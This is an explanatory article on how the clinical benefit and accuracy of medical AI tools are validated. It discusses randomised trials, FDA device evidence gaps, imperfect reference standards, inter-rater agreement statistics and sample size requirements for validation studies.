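# Validating the Clinical Benefit of Medical AI When Patient Outcome Data Are Scarce

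## What counts as clinical benefit from AI, and how often has it been shown?

Medical AI is software that learns patterns from past patients' data and applies them to new patients. It might mark a suspicious spot on a scan, estimate the risk of a complication, or warn an emergency operator that a caller is probably describing a cardiac arrest. Developers usually test it by comparing its output with answers from experts or medical records. A high score shows that the tool reproduces those answers, but not that using it makes patients healthier, which is much harder to establish.

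Clinical benefit from an AI tool is an improvement in how patients feel, function or survive that would not have happened without the tool. The evidence for it comes from patient outcomes, such as death, complications, recovery and readmission to hospital.

### From output to outcome

Researchers at Imperial College London gave British GP surgeries a stethoscope with built-in AI. According to the British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*, GPs use it when a patient has breathlessness, tiredness or swollen legs. The GP holds the device, which is the size of a playing card, against the patient's chest to record the heart's sounds and electrical signals. An algorithm then reports to a smartphone whether the patient is at risk of heart failure (a heart that does not pump blood properly). If the GP acts on a positive result, the patient has a blood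 test and a heart scan. If those confirm the diagnosis, the patient can start medicines. If the medicines work, the patient avoids an emergency admission or lives longer.

The AI's output can influence the clinician's decision, the decision can change the care the patient receives, and that care can change the patient's outcome. Any of these links can fail.

In the stethoscope project, two-thirds of the people the device flagged for heart failure turned out on further testing not to have it. After 12 months, 70% of the GP surgeries had given up the device or used it rarely. Medcalf reports in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* that the researchers attribute this to the device adding steps to consultations and fitting badly with electronic record systems.

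An AI tool can do its task well without benefiting patients. *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* (McCradden, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of computer-aided cancer screening. The software finds abnormalities reliably, but so many of them are benign that finding them may bring only anxiety and low-value tests. The paper compares an AI model to a drug, which helps nobody unless the right patient takes the right dose on the right schedule, and argues that the model should be tested together with the practices around it. It applies this argument to IDx-DR, a system that detects eye disease in people with diabetes. The system's main trial established how accurately it detected the disease, but did not test whether detection slowed the disease or got patients to a specialist sooner, so benefit to patients remained a hypothesis.

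Researchers can measure the effect of medical AI at any point on the chain from the tool's output to the patient's outcome. A process measure describes how clinicians gave care, such as whether the GP ordered a scan or how long the patient waited for it. A surrogate endpoint is an earlier or easier measurement that stands in for the patient outcome, such as blood pressure for strokes. Both are quicker and cheaper to collect than data on deaths or hospital admissions, and most trials of medical AI rely on them.

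### How to read the numbers

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a tool flags, and specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. In a trial at Copenhagen's emergency call centre, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, ran a model on 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 concerned a cardiac arrest. The model had a sensitivity of 85.0%, against 77.5% for the human dispatchers, and a specificity of 97.4%, against 99.6%. Almost 168,000 of the calls did not concern a cardiac arrest, and the model wrongly flagged 2.6% of them. That is about 4,400 false alarms and some 940 correct ones, so fewer than one in five of the model's alerts was right.

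To learn whether the alerts helped, the team ran a randomised trial. For each call the model flagged, a computer randomly decided whether the dispatcher would see the alert. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything else, including unrecorded factors, so any difference between them comes from either the alert or chance. Among the flagged calls that were cardiac arrests, dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%) with the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They were no faster with the alert either.

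Two problems explain most of this. Dispatchers recognized nine in ten of these arrests without help, so the alert mostly repeated what they already knew. And in 22 cases, they did not act on the alert on their screen and missed the arrest.

The 95% confidence interval for the 2.6-percentage-point gain runs from about 1.6 points worse to 6.8 points better. This is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, and intervals calculated this way contain the true value 95 times in 100. The range includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant, but it also includes gains that would matter to people whose hearts have stopped.

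Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if that effect is real. The Copenhagen team planned for 95% power to detect a 10-point gain. They based the 10 points on the gap between model and dispatchers in an earlier study. But the trial analysed only arrests that the model had caught, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of those without its help, so the gain could not exceed 9.5 points. If the true gain was 2.6 points, a trial of this size would have slightly less than a one-in-four chance of detecting it.

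*Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) randomised whole GP practices, 96 to receive the stethoscope and 109 to continue usual care. The rate of new heart failure diagnoses in the stethoscope practices was 0.94 times the rate in the others (confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02), which is consistent with anything from a 14% lower rate to a 2% higher one.

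Yet in August 2025, months before the paper came out, newspapers covering a conference talk on the same trial had reported that the device doubled the detection of heart failure. Thomas Lumley, a biostatistician, explains the discrepancy in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026). The talk compared patients whom a GP had examined with the device against selected patients from the control practices, which gave a ratio of 2.33, with an interval from 1.28 to 4.26. But nobody had randomised patients to an examination. Florian Klinglmueller, commenting on the post, pointed out that the examined patients were older and had more high blood pressure and kidney disease, all of which make heart failure more likely.

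This is confounding, which means that the compared groups differ in something other than the treatment that also affects the outcome. The team adjusted for the differences it had recorded, but only randomisation deals with the ones it had not. The doubling may still be partly real. GPs recorded 12,725 examinations in practices with 701,933 registered patients, so even a device that worked well could hardly have changed the practice totals. Because the trial counted diagnoses, even a clear rise would not have shown whether patients did better.

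### Devices on the American market

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) counted how many of the AI-enabled devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by 5 December 2025 have evidence from further along the chain. Most such devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already authorised but does not require a new clinical trial.

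One program searched PubMed, the main index of medical papers, for each device's name and maker alongside words such as "mortality" and "readmission". Another collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's public summaries of 510(k) devices, and the team then searched PubMed for papers containing those numbers. Reviewers extracted the details of each trial by hand.

They found registered prospective trials for 34 devices, or 2.5%, although they label four of those trials retrospective in their own breakdown. Twelve devices had results posted on the official registry and twelve had a peer-reviewed paper. Only three devices, 0.2% of the total, had a trial whose primary endpoint was a patient outcome such as death, major illness, daily functioning or quality of life. (The primary endpoint is the measurement investigators choose in advance to judge a trial.) Another 28 trials used diagnostic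 accuracy or some other surrogate endpoint, and three used process measures. Twenty-five of the 34 trials enrolled 500 people or fewer. Radiology, which accounts for 1,059 of the devices, had three trials.

The true numbers are probably higher. Some FDA summaries were unavailable, companies keep some studies private, and the team did not look systematically for unregistered studies. Trials that began after clearance would also be easy to miss, because the summary would not normally include their numbers. Even ten times as many outcome trials would cover only about 2% of the devices. An earlier analysis, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, also found few randomised trials. Of 691 devices cleared up to 2023, 368 had any reported study details, and six of those studies were randomised trials.

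Without studies of their effect on patients, the other 1,354 devices cannot be assumed to help, harm or make no difference. ASCO AI in Oncology's *FDA-Cleared AI Faces an Evidence Gap* (2026) also warns against reading the count as proof that the devices are unsafe or ineffective. The FDA does some monitoring that the public cannot see, and without a matching count for non-AI devices, nobody can tell how much of the gap is specific to AI. A mortality trial would make little sense for some tools, such as BoneXpert, which estimates a child's bone age and mainly saves radiologists time. The main problem is that doctors and hospitals cannot check for themselves whether a device improves care, which is why Abulibdeh and colleagues propose staged evidence requirements.

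### What the randomised trials measured

Counting by device leaves out AI tools that never went through the FDA. Two systematic reviews from 2026 start from the trials instead.

Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, found 54 randomised trials across all of healthcare. They rated 40 as positive, nine as neutral, four as mixed and one as negative, though their trial-by-trial table gives 39 positive and five mixed. The 74% success rate is less impressive than it sounds because they rated each trial on whatever endpoint its investigators had chosen. The trials used at least 30 different measuring instruments, including the share of colonoscopies that find a precancerous growth, daily step counts, and users' satisfaction with an exercise app. One trial counted as positive because software added 4.6 times as many missing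 diagnoses to patients' records, though clinicians accepted only 22.1% of its alerts and later measures of care quality did not significantly improve.

Some trials did measure patient outcomes, using pain or depression scores to record how patients felt. Many of these trials were small and brief, and the patients knew which group they were in. One compared a chatbot with a waiting list in 70 students over two weeks. The reviewers' ratings were also inconsistent. Two trials found AI non-inferior, meaning not worse than the usual approach by more than a margin fixed in advance, but the reviewers scored the one on planning radiotherapy as positive and the one on diabetes prevention as neutral.

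Ceccarelli and colleagues did not pool the results, because the tools, patients and endpoints differed too much for an average to be meaningful, so they report a tally rather than an overall effect size. They judged 16 trials to be at low risk of bias, 26 to raise some concerns and 12 to be at high risk.

Only two of the 54 had death as their primary endpoint, and both favoured AI. In a Taiwanese trial of 15,965 hospital patients, doctors in one group received alerts from an AI that reads electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Within 90 days, 3.6% of that group had died, compared with 4.3% of the other. The hazard ratio, which compares death rates over time, was 0.83, with an interval of 0.70 to 0.99 that only just excludes 1, the value for no effect. The other trial tested decision support for pneumonia in American emergency departments and reported 38% lower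 odds of death within 30 days. Ceccarelli and colleagues rated it at high risk of bias. A review of pneumonia care, *Non-antimicrobial interventions in recovery from community-acquired pneumonia in adults*, describes what appears to be the same trial as "stepped-wedge, cluster-controlled" rather than randomised. In a stepped-wedge design, groups of hospitals start using the tool at different times, so a general improvement in care can look like an effect of the tool unless the analysis accounts for it.

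The heart disease and stroke trials were similar enough to pool some results. Ong, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, found 31 randomised trials, of which 22 reported a significant benefit on the primary endpoint and nine did not. Most of those endpoints were intermediate, such as minutes saved on a scan, new diagnoses or prescriptions. The reviewers counted three trials with a hard clinical endpoint. One was the Taiwanese mortality trial discussed above, another measured new strokes, heart attacks and vascular deaths, and the third measured recurrence of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that patients often do not feel.

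The table gives the pooled results. A risk ratio is the risk in the AI group divided by the risk in the comparison group. The certainty ratings come from GRADE, a standard scale on which evidence from randomised trials starts at "high" and drops for each weakness.

| Outcome | Trials | AI compared with usual care (95% confidence interval) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major cardiovascular events | 3 | Risk ratio 0.74 (0.58 to 0.96) | Low |
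| Systolic blood pressure | 3 | 3.18 mm Hg lower (5.50 to 0.86 lower) | Low |
| Diastolic blood pressure | 3 | 1.30 mm Hg lower (3.96 lower to 1.37 higher) | Low |
| Heart failure diagnoses | 4 | Risk ratio 1.22 (0.70 to 2.14) | Low |
| Atrial fibrillation diagnoses | 2 | Risk ratio 1.27 (0.49 to 3.28) | Very low |
| Use of heart ultrasound | 2 | Risk ratio 1.03 (0.69 to 1.53) | Very low |

Only the top row concerns patient outcomes. The effect is about 11 fewer events per 1,000 patients, which would be a worthwhile benefit. But more than 90% of the patients come from a single Chinese stroke trial of 21,603 people, and the result loses statistical significance if any one of the three trials is left out. This is partly because the reviewers' method gives very wide confidence intervals when only two trials remain.

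The stethoscope trial contributes 1.55 million of the review's 1.69 million patients, but nearly all of them were people on a practice's register whom no GP ever examined with the device, so the total overstates how many patients were examined with AI. The trial's result differs from those of the other three trials of heart failure detection, and excluding it raises the risk ratio to 1.36, with an interval from 1.00 to 1.85. Ong and colleagues judged seven of the 31 trials to be at low risk of bias.

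Both reviews mostly cover older kinds of AI. Only one of the cardiovascular trials tested a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, and its endpoint was specialists' preference among clinical assessments. Neither review includes the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, a language-model assistant for primary-care clinicians.

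## Why is the correct answer so often unknown in medicine?

With so few trials, the case for most medical AI rests on accuracy, meaning how often the tool's output matches the right answer. Researchers call the right answer the ground truth and the procedure that supplies it the reference standard. This may be a confirmatory test such as a biopsy, the opinion of one or more experts, or follow-up to see what happens to the patient. Which treatment was best also depends on the counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened to the same patient under the care they did not receive. Tests, experts and follow-up can all give the wrong answer, and nobody can observe a counterfactual outcome.

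### Confirmatory tests

A biopsy, in which a doctor removes tissue for examination under a microscope, is the usual ground truth for cancer. Because it is invasive, doctors take one only when they strongly suspect cancer. *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* raises this problem for the evaluation of any new test. If an AI tool and a radiologist both judge a mammogram normal, the patient doesn't get a biopsy. If they both missed a cancer, the study either counts the patient as healthy or leaves them out, and the tool's sensitivity looks better than it is.

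Even with a biopsy, a pathologist has to interpret the tissue. Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens*, compared 6,900 readings of breast biopsies with the diagnoses of a three-expert panel, and 5,194 (75.3%) matched. Agreement was highest for invasive cancer and lower for ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts) and atypia (cells that look abnormal but are not cancer). Everyday agreement is probably better, because the researchers chose difficult specimens and the pathologists saw only one slide per case.

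Pathologists also sometimes disagree with their own earlier diagnoses. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites research in which pathologists re-read their cases after six months. They repeated their diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of ductal carcinomas in situ and 53% of atypias. The ground truth is therefore least reliable for borderline cases, where a second opinion from software would be most useful.

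### How much do experts disagree?

Many conditions can't be confirmed by biopsy, so experts supply the labels. Their time is expensive, and a dataset with only one label per case doesn't show whether experts disagree. To measure disagreement, researchers give the same cases to several experts, such as two radiologists who each read the same 100 chest X-rays, and usually report a statistic called kappa.

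| | B: pneumonia | B: no pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: pneumonia** | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| **A: no pneumonia** | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Raters A and B agree on 85 of 100 X-rays, but some of that agreement could be chance. A calls pneumonia on 25% of the X-rays and B on 20%. If both were guessing at those rates, they would both say "pneumonia" on 5% of X-rays (0.25 × 0.20) and both say "no pneumonia" on 60% (0.75 × 0.80), for 65% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than guessing. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters, and weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses on a graded scale.

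Kappa also depends on how common the condition is. If each radiologist called pneumonia on 10 of the 100 X-rays, and three of those X-rays were the same, they would agree on 86, slightly more than before. But kappa would fall to 0.22, because two people who nearly always say "no" often agree by chance. Kappas from different groups of patients are therefore hard to compare.

Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, has no definitive test. In *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable*, Rhee, Kadri and colleagues (2016) asked American physicians to classify five written cases, each covering a patient's whole hospital stay, as sepsis, severe sepsis, septic shock, inflammation without infection, or none of these. Ninety-four replied, about one in six, and most were intensive care specialists. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.29. It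 fell to 0.11 without one deliberately obvious case, which 90 of the 94 called septic shock. For a patient with suspected pneumonia and a history of heart failure, 34% diagnosed septic shock and 30% chose "none of the above". Physicians who felt strongly confident about the definitions agreed with each other no more than the rest did.

Doctors assessing real patients agree somewhat more. *Physician agreement on the diagnosis of sepsis in the intensive care unit* (Lopansri, Miller and colleagues, 2019) covered 249 patients at seven American hospitals. The kappa between the treating doctor's first impression and an outside panel's later diagnosis was 0.58. It was 0.79 for local investigators who reviewed the records at discharge, although the panel had already seen their conclusions. This version of kappa assumes that, with three possible answers, raters agree by chance one time in three, so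 the figures are not directly comparable with the survey's.

Disagreement among experts carries over into the AI that learns from them. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) used ratings from 11 intensive care consultants in Glasgow, who had each graded the same 60 sets of patient readings from A (stable) to E (severely unstable). Agreement among the consultants, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.383. The team then trained one model on each consultant's ratings and ran all 11 on 2,600 records from another intensive care dataset. The average kappa between pairs of models was 0.255, so how ill a new patient appeared to be depended heavily on which consultant's ratings the model had learned from.

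### Votes and discussions

When several experts label the same case, researchers need a way to combine their labels into one answer. A majority vote takes the most common label. In adjudication, the experts discuss each disagreement until they reach a consensus, or a senior colleague decides.

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, compared majority voting with discussion for grading retinal photographs from people with diabetes. Three retina specialists graded 1,958 images alone, then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. Of the images that the consensus graded as moderate or worse disease, each specialist alone had caught between 74.4% and 82.1%. A majority vote of the three caught 88.1%, and the rest were identified only through discussion. The team also checked the votes of three general ophthalmologists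 against the consensus. The most common causes of error were overlooked tiny bulges in blood vessels (36%) and marks such as dust on the lens (20%).

These percentages assume that the consensus was right, and there is some support for that. In *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, panels working remotely matched the grades from the standard procedure with weighted kappas between 0.92 and 0.96. Adjudication is therefore repeatable, but panels with the same training could repeat the same mistake. It is also slow. Krause and colleagues used it only for the 3,737 images that tuned their model and the 1,958 that tested it, and trained the model on more than 1.6 million images with labels that took less work.

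Both methods replace a range of opinion with a single label. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) gives the example of bone marrow samples, where experts classify cells by eye. After a vote, nothing in the data shows which cells were borderline. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculated that if 60% of experts choose the majority label, another expert of the same kind will match it, and so be scored correct, about 60% of the time, however skilled they are. They checked this on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled. Three other radiologists matched the majority 95% of the time where the five had been nearly or fully unanimous, and 63% of the time where they had split three to two.

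A test with many cases on which the labelers disagreed can make a weak AI look like an expert. For spotting medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers, Elangovan and colleagues used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are correct. Where the labels were near unanimous, the radiologists scored 0.98 and led GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 by more than 0.22. Where the labels were split, the radiologists fell to 0.72, while the AI models barely changed and came out ahead at about 0.76. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately for cases with high and low agreement, which requires several labels per case. They also regard a lone adjudicator's decision as one more opinion, since a different adjudicator might have decided otherwise.

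### Scoring an AI against a reference that errs

If 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, a reference standard that is 80% sensitive and 95% specific finds 80 of them and wrongly labels 45 of the 900 healthy patients as ill. A perfect AI tested against this standard would flag all 100 ill patients and nobody else.

| | Reference: ill | Reference: healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ill (AI flags)** | 80 | 20 | 100 |
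| **Healthy (AI does not flag)** | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| **Total** | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The reference labels 125 patients as ill and the AI flags 80 of them, so the AI's sensitivity appears to be 80/125, or 64%. Its specificity appears to be 855/875, or about 98%. The 45 healthy patients whom the reference labelled as ill count as cases the AI missed, and the 20 ill patients whom the reference overlooked count as the AI's false alarms.

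The size of the distortion depends on how common the disease is. With the same reference, the perfect AI would appear 94% sensitive if half the patients were ill, but only 14% sensitive if one in 100 were, because the reference's false positives would then far outnumber the real cases. Disease is usually rare among people being screened.

An AI that copies the reference's mistakes would score much higher than the perfect AI. If it flags exactly the 125 patients whom the reference labels as ill, it scores 100% on both measures, even though it misses 20 ill patients and raises 45 false alarms. Something close to this can happen when developers train and test a model on labels from the same source.

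Public datasets contain many doubtful labels. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists re-read 120 images from two such datasets, and each agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, tested how much the choice of reference matters for knee X-rays. Fifty-one secondary-school students looked for osteoarthritis in 50 images, with and without help from an AI trained on labels from the same public dataset. Measured against the dataset's labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the AI's help, a statistically significant gain. A radiologist and two trainees then regraded the images and judged 23 of the 50 to be indeterminate. Measured against the new grades for the other 27, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not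 statistically significant.

Having fewer images explains part of the change, but the gain was also not significant when the team kept all 50 and counted the indeterminate ones as either all healthy or all diseased. The three readers behind the new reference also agreed poorly before they discussed the images, with a kappa of only 0.18 on the five-grade scale. Baltay and colleagues present their panel as a competing reference and do not claim it is better.

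If earlier studies have established how often the reference errs, researchers can correct the scores with algebra, as *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* describes. In the example above, the AI flags 100 patients and the reference confirms 80. Let x be the number of flagged patients who are ill and y the number who are healthy, so x + y = 100. The reference flags 80% of ill patients and 5% of healthy ones, so 0.80x + 0.05y = 80, which gives x = 100 and y = 0. The same calculation on the reference's 125 positives shows that 100 of the 1,000 patients are ill, so the AI found them all.

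This works only if the reference and the AI err independently. Among ill patients, the reference must be no more likely to miss those the AI also misses, and the same must hold for false alarms among healthy patients. For the AI that copies the reference, the equations give 158 ill patients among the 125 it flagged, which is impossible. If the two shared only some of their errors, the answer could be wrong and still look plausible.

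### Estimating accuracy without a trusted reference

The reference's error rates are often also unknown. Latent class analysis estimates the accuracy of several imperfect tests together without a reference, treating each patient's true condition as hidden ("latent"). The tests can include an AI's output and a radiologist's reading.

With three yes-or-no tests, each patient has one of eight patterns of results. If P is the share of patients who are ill, the expected share with the pattern positive, positive, negative is

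P × Se₁ × Se₂ × (1 − Se₃) + (1 − P) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × Sp₃

where Se and Sp are each test's sensitivity and specificity. The first half covers ill patients and the second half healthy ones. The analysis looks for the values that best reproduce the observed shares of all eight patterns. There are seven unknowns: P, three sensitivities and three specificities. The eight shares add up to 100%, so they provide seven separate pieces of information, which is just enough. Two tests would provide three pieces of information for five unknowns.

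Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the tests err independently once the patient's true condition is fixed, but real tests often don't. Every test detects a severe infection more easily, and every reader of a chest X-ray has trouble seeing a tumour hidden behind the heart, including an AI trained on radiologists' labels. When tests make the same mistakes, the analysis counts their agreement as evidence that they are right.

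Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, used simulated patients, whose true condition they knew, to measure the effect of wrongly assuming that tests make errors independently. Each of their 1,000 datasets had 500 people and five tests: a laboratory culture with a specificity of 99%, and four blood tests that tended to miss the same infected people. When the analysis assumed independent errors, its 95% interval for the culture's specificity contained the true value in only 8.3% of the datasets, probably because an infected person whom only the culture detected looked like a healthy person with a false positive culture. When the analysis allowed for shared misses, the interval contained the true value in 96.9% of the datasets.

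Treating the culture as perfect was even worse. It made the blood tests' specificity look 10 to 20 percentage points lower than it was, and the intervals never contained the true value. Keddie and colleagues conclude that latent class analysis, even when its independence assumption is wrong, is better than treating an imperfect test as perfect.

With real patients, nobody can check which statistical assumptions are right. Keddie and colleagues reanalysed data from 320 people in Thailand with fever and suspected melioidosis, a bacterial infection. They estimated that culture had a sensitivity of 61% if the tests erred independently, 67% if the blood tests shared errors in both infected and uninfected people, and 74% if they shared errors only in uninfected people. The assumptions behind the 67% estimate fitted the observed patterns best. Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification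 of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, faced a similar problem in estimating how often an AI would agree with a new pathologist about 1,144 cell nuclei from five patients. The estimates ranged from 42% to 65%, depending on assumptions about how readers and the AI vary together. Even a firm estimate would not have shown how often the AI was correct, because it and the pathologist can agree and both be wrong.

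Latent class analysis also assumes that all the tests detect the same thing, as *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* points out. A culture detects a current infection, but an antibody test may also detect a past one, and then it is unclear whether the hidden condition represents current or past infection.

### What happens to the patient, and what would have happened

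Waiting to see what happens avoids much of this. If an AI predicts that a patient will die within 30 days, researchers can check the prediction 30 days later without relying on anyone's opinion. But the wait may be years for a slow-growing cancer, and patients who move away or change hospitals are lost to the study. Outcomes in medical records also have their own biases.

Treatment can also hide the correct answer. Suppose an AI correctly warns that a patient is about to deteriorate, doctors act on the warning, and the patient recovers. In the data, that warning counts as a false alarm. Some outcomes also depend on doctors' decisions. Sylolypavan and colleagues checked their 11 models against whether patients died in intensive care or left it alive, but doctors partly decide when a patient leaves.

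Following a patient after treatment cannot show whether another treatment would have worked better. Suppose a patient with pneumonia takes one antibiotic and recovers in six days. To judge whether it was the best choice, a doctor would need to know how quickly the same patient would have recovered on another antibiotic. That recovery never happened, so even a complete and accurate record would not contain it. For some long-term conditions, a patient can try two drugs in turn, but the disease may change before the second drug, or the first drug may still be having an effect. This method also cannot be used when the outcome is death or the treatment is an operation that surgeons can do only once.

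Kaul and Khurshid (2026) argue in *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* that doctors also never see how their patients would have done on a different treatment, which limits what they can learn about treatment from their own experience. A radiologist who misses a tumour may find out when it grows, but a physician who chooses the weaker of two adequate drugs sees the patient recover and has no reason to reconsider. Asking experts to label the best treatment therefore doesn't reveal how patients would have done on the alternatives.

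A randomised trial can show whether a treatment helps a group of patients on average, but not which patients it helped. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients die with usual care and 80 of every 1,000 die with a new treatment. Because patients were assigned at random, the treatment prevents about 20 deaths per 1,000 on balance. It may have saved 20 and harmed nobody, or saved 100 who would otherwise have died and killed 80 who would otherwise have lived. Both would produce the same death rates. Researchers therefore cannot judge an AI's treatment recommendations patient by patient, and can only test whether groups of patients do better on average when doctors follow its advice.

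## What can a small dataset say about a model's accuracy?

Even when every label is correct, a dataset may contain too few sick patients to show how accurate a model is. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have the disease, and the model finds 18 of them. Its sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. Adding 99,000 healthy patients would not narrow that interval, because sensitivity is calculated only from patients who have the disease.

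### Counting events

An event is one occurrence of the outcome a study counts, here one patient with the disease. The standard error of a sensitivity, which measures how much it varies by chance from one sample to the next, is

√(sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / number of events)

If a model detects 18 of 20 cases of a disease, its observed sensitivity is 90%, with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 20), or 0.067. The textbook 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed sensitivity, giving 77% to 103%. The upper limit exceeds 100%, which is impossible, because the method breaks down with small samples and with proportions near 0 or 100%. Wilson's method gives 70% to 97%. It calculates a standard error for each possible true sensitivity and keeps the values that lie within 1.96 standard errors of the observed 90%.

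| Patients with the disease | Found by the model | 95% interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 70% to 97% |
| 100 | 90 | 83% to 94% |
| 500 | 450 | 87% to 92% |

*Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to give the number of patients a study needs. Estimating a sensitivity of 90% with a confidence interval 10 points wide takes about 140 patients with the disease. The study therefore needs 280 patients in total if half of them have the disease, or 7,000 if 2% do.

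### When nobody has come to harm

A tool may harm patients even if a study of it records no harm. If the tool harms a fraction p of patients, the chance of seeing no harm in n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 patients without harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, using the tool on 100,000 patients would harm about 1,000 of them.

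Only patients who could have suffered the harm count towards n. If a tool reads 10,000 scans, 60 of which show cancer, and misses no cancers, the upper limit on its miss rate is 3/60, or 5%. The rule also assumes that the researchers would have noticed any harm and that future patients will resemble the ones studied.

### Subgroups

Suppose 4 of the 20 sick patients belong to a minority ethnic group, and the model finds 3 of those 4 and 15 of the other 16. Its sensitivity is then 75% in the minority group (interval 30% to 95%) and 94% in everyone else (interval 72% to 99%). This large gap depends on a single patient. If the model had also found the minority patient it missed, its sensitivity in that group would have been 100%, with an interval from 51% to 100%. As a rough guide, a subgroup with a fifth of the events has an interval about 2.2 times (the square root of five) as wide as the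 full group's.

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, make the same point about checking models for unfairness. How precisely a study can compare missed cases between groups depends on the number of sick patients in the smaller group, whatever its total size. To have 80% power to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, a study needs about 200 sick patients in each group. If 2% of patients have the disease, each group must include about 10,000 patients. An audit may therefore find no disparity only because the subgroup was too small.

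Combining characteristics shrinks the groups further. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity in clinical* (2026) looked for patients on whom clinical models disagree. Its clearest adequately powered result was for the broad group with a heart diagnosis, and estimates for smaller groups within it were less certain.

### How large should an external validation be?

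External validation means testing a finished model on patients from a different place or time than those used to build it. An old rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients who have the event and 100 who do not. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) replace this rule with a sample size calculation for each model and setting. Investigators choose how narrow a confidence interval they want for each of four performance measures, calculate how many patients each measure requires, and recruit the largest of those numbers.

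Two of the measures concern calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which events occur. The observed/expected ratio is the number of events that occurred divided by the number the model predicted, and is ideally 1. The calibration slope, also ideally 1, measures whether the predictions are spread out correctly. A slope below 1 means that the high predictions are too high and the low ones too low.

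The c statistic measures discrimination as the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has the event than to one who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For yes-or-no outcomes, it is the same as the area under the curve (AUC) that many AI papers report. The fourth measure, net benefit, weighs correct alerts against false ones.

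Riley and colleagues applied the criteria to a model that predicts which adults in hospital with Covid-19 will deteriorate, meaning that they will need breathing support or critical care, or die. About 43% of these patients deteriorated.

| Measure | Target width of 95% interval | Patients needed | Events needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed/expected ratio | 0.22 | 423 | 182 |
| Calibration slope | 0.30 | 949 | 408 |
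| c statistic | 0.10 | 347 | 149 |
| Net benefit, acting at 10% risk | 0.20 | 38 | 16 |
| Net benefit, acting at 30% risk | 0.20 | 407 | 175 |

The validation therefore needs 949 patients. (For the last row, Whittle and colleagues list 278 patients, which is close to what the published formula gives, but the calibration slope still sets the total.)

Calibration usually needs the most events because it concerns the size of the predicted risks across their whole range. The c statistic depends only on whether the model ranks patients in the right order, and net benefit depends on what happens at one cut-off. Researchers estimate the calibration slope by fitting a line that relates predictions to outcomes, and the estimate is imprecise if most patients have similar predicted risks. Riley and colleagues found that a narrower spread of risks would raise the requirement above 949.

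In one simulation of 100 validation studies with 100 patients each, the model's predictions were exactly right. Yet among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the estimated event rate ranged from about 0% to 30% depending on the sample, so a small study could easily make an accurate model look dangerous.

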